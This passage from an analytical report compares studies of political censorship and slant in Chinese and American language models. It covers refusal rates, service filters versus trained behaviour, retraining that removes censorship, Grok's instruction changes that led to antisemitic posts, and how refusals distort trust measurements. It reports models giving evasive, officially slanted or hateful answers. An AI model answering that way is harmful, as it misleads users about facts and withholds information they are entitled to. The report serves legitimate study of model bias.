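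This comparison is weaker evidence against the corpus as a whole being the cause of refusals, because text in one language can affect answers in another, as Chinese scripted news did in the Llama experiment. The GPT models provide better evidence, because they had also learned from Chinese web pages, including official text, and almost never refused in Chinese. Models also usually learn in post-training to apologise and decline as an AI assistant, whereas a gap in the corpus is more likely to produce ignorance or a mistake.

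Next, Pan and Xu compared the full set with 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that China allows people to discuss, at least from the official point of view. The Chinese models refused these much less often and came closer to the other models. Weaker technology or a generally cautious style is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, since either should affect harmless questions too. A censored corpus could still have caused it. Pan and Xu confirmed that the 30 topics were less sensitive by finding them on Baidu, a censored search engine, so a Chinese corpus would also contain plenty of text on them.

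Finally, Pan and Xu looked at timing. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. American models changed little over the same period. This pattern is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it depends on a single early model, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its lower refusal rate, as they point out.

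The paper concludes that regulation "may be an important factor" but that the study does not establish a causal link. That is a fair reading of the inaccurate answers, which could come from missing text, deliberate training or both. The case for regulation is stronger for refusals, because it is hard to see how a corpus alone would make one group of models decline a third or more of the questions while others, trained on much of the same web text, answer nearly all of them.

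### In the model or in the service?

Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' APIs, so a refusal could have come from the model's parameters or from a filter the company added. The difference matters for open-weight models because people can run them without the company's filters.

In *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, Reddy (2026) found a case in which the service seemed responsible. In July 2026 he tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre. He asked it the same three questions in Z.ai's chat service and on servers outside China.

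| Question | Z.ai's service | Hosts outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Was 4 June 1989 a massacre? | Blank reply | Yes, with a range of death tolls |
| Is Taiwan a country? | Security warning | An account of its disputed status |
| Strongest criticisms of China's leadership? | Official messaging | Detailed criticism |

The blank reply and the warning almost certainly came from filters. The source of the official messaging is less clear, because it could have come from hidden instructions to the model or from a substitute text. Reddy concludes that the censorship is "bolted on at the point of deployment". That is plausible for GLM-5.2 on these questions, though he ran each one only once. His results don't show that the model treats China even-handedly on other subjects, or that other Chinese models work the same way.

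DeepSeek's models evidently censor answers even without the company's own filters. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites a study that ran DeepSeek-R1 locally rather than through the company's service and still found censorship. The Oversight Board's results for DeepSeek-V3 also support this, since they did not depend on those filters.

The evidence on Qwen also suggests that the behavior comes from the model's parameters. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported in October 2026 that the model doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. This alone could mean either that the corpus contained little about the events or that post-training taught the model to avoid them.

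A more specific measurement from the same month comes from the company Interpretic AI, which put Pan and Xu's questions to the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. A model judge rated 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects as censored, compared with 4 for a version whose parameters the company had altered, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net. If the figures are right, the model had learned information that its answers normally left out, so gaps in its training text can't be the main reason for its evasions. But the company didn't name the judge or mention any human check. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the English version of the report, adds that nobody outside the company had replicated the result by 1 November. Interpretic also publishes the altered model, which gives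 it an interest in a large difference.

A company can censor through both the model itself and a separate filter. The same report cites 2025 tests in which Qwen's downloadable models censored criticism of China. The commercial version also returned many errors, which the testers attributed to an additional filter.

The software around a model can affect its answers even without filtering them. Chinese models typically refused less and leaned less towards China when Ozerov ran them inside programs designed for coding agents.

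### Trained to be positive

Refusals are the most visible restriction, but developers can also train a model to answer favourably. The Chinese central government encourages this in Article 5 of the Measures, which calls for content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting".

The China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) presents evidence that Alibaba did something similar with Qwen3. When asked about China's international reputation, the model praised the country's renewable energy and poverty reduction but left out the mostly negative views that surveys have found abroad. The researchers also got it to write out the rules it was supposedly following, which included keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the rules called for neutral and objective answers.

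The researchers' method suggested to the model that it had such rules, so the model may have invented the wording. The contrast between countries is better evidence, because the same method should have had the same effect on each. But the contrast can't show whether Alibaba trained the model to favour China or the model learned to do so from official text.

Deliberate training somewhat better explains the result of an earlier test by the China Media Project. The researchers asked another Qwen3 model, three times each in Chinese, Danish and English, whether negative opinion abroad is a risk to China's national security. The model discussed the question in Chinese and Danish, but in English it repeated the official line, including the claim that negative opinion often results from misinformation or "deliberate smearing". If Chinese state media in the corpus were the cause, the official line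 should have been strongest in Chinese. Alibaba may have trained the model specifically for English-speaking readers, as the researchers suggest, but one question is not enough to establish that.

### What remains after retraining in Japan

Foreign companies often build products on Chinese open-weight models, and Ito and Takaguchi tested how far the restrictions persist in models built this way. They put 300 Chinese-language questions from a semi-official test set to 25 models and counted the replies that contained phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model". The 17 Chinese models gave such replies to 40.7 per cent of the questions. Four Japanese models, made by training Qwen further, gave them to 11.7 per cent, and four of Meta's Llama models to 5.8 per cent.

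The Japanese average combines two models that never refused or hedged with two that did so for 11 and 35.7 per cent of questions. All four had received further pretraining on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why only two had lost the restriction. An answer from one of the two that still refused or hedged described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China. The main measure would not count such a statement because it contains no phrase of refusal.

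The comparison with Llama probably exaggerates the effect of Chinese rules. Two of the four Llama models were first-generation models, which Meta did not train as chat assistants. Of the other two, Llama 2 13B refused 21.3 per cent of the questions. Many questions asked for help with manipulation, such as using false information to win support for Uyghur independence, and a cautious American developer might also want its model to decline them.

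Among the downloadable Chinese models, the rate was 65.7 per cent for an early DeepSeek model and 67 per cent for one version of Qwen, but only 5 and 8.7 per cent for the two Baichuan 2 models. Yet BaiChuan refused more than any other model in Pan and Xu's test. The two studies used different questions and perhaps different versions of the models, but another possible reason for the discrepancy is that BaiChuan relied more on filters in its service.

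Other developers have had mixed results removing the official slant from Chinese models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's models claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence shows the state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the slant. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original lean could reappear. A model's origin can therefore still affect its answers after a company in another country retrains and renames it.

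### Grok, Gemini and the order on "woke AI"

American developers also change their models' political answers. In May 2025 xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's hidden instructions and started publishing them. In July it added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction.

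The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions during this period. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. xAI also released a new model that week, so the instructions may not explain the whole change. Even so, answers on subjects related to trust in government and economic policy changed within about two months while the company's home country stayed the same.

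In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as racially diverse. Google said it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. That year, it also restricted Gemini's answers about elections and sent users to its search engine instead, although no American law required this restriction or the pause on pictures.

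President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing on 23 July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build into their models. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

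| | China's Interim Measures | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Services for the public in mainland China | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Standard for content | Core socialist values, and no harm to the nation's image or unity | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality |
| When it applies | Before release, with later inspections | When an agency buys a model, and during the contract |
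| Possible penalty | Correction, suspension or punishment under other laws | Loss of the contract, with the seller paying to remove the model |

Both governments have views about which answers are acceptable, but the American order is much narrower. A company can ignore it and still sell its chatbot to the public, whereas a Chinese company can't legally offer a public service that breaks the Measures. But a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for all its customers, and the order would then affect ordinary users too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because developers revise their models every few months for many reasons.

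### A refusal is not an opinion

A model that refuses to say whether a government deserves trust has expressed neither trust nor distrust. It may refuse because it lacks the information, because the law bans an answer, or because a single word triggered the refusal. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao.

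Refusals still affect any trust score, because the researcher has to decide how to count them. A hypothetical model might give 40 favourable and 60 critical answers to 100 questions about a government if it answered them all. If post-training makes it refuse 45 of the questions it would have answered critically, 40 favourable and 15 critical answers remain.

| Treatment of the 45 refusals | Favourable, % |
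|---|---|
| Leave them out | 73 |
| Count them as favourable | 85 |
| Count them as critical | 40 |
| Count half of them as favourable | 62.5 |

The same model looks clearly trusting or mildly distrustful depending on the rule. The lowest figure is right here only because the example assumes that the model would have answered every refused question critically. A real model might also refuse questions it would have given flattering answers to, for instance because its developer blocks all mention of a leader's name.

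Without knowing what the refusals hide, a researcher can only give a range. If r is the share of questions refused and f is the favourable share of the answers given, then:

f(1 − r) ≤ favourable share with no refusals ≤ f(1 − r) + r

The width of the range always equals the refusal rate, r. Almost all the Americans in the World Values Survey answered the question about confidence in their government, so their range is less than 1 percentage point wide. At BaiChuan's refusal rate of 60 per cent, the range would be 60 points wide, about the same as the gap between the Chinese and American publics. BaiChuan's rate comes from questions chosen for their sensitivity, and a survey question about confidence might get fewer refusals, but even a rate of 10 per cent is enough to hide most of the smaller differences between models.

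Comparing two models only on questions that both answered removes the arithmetic problem, but the remaining questions are likely to be the milder ones, on which the models differ least. Forcing models to answer doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Ozerov required yes-or-no replies, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.
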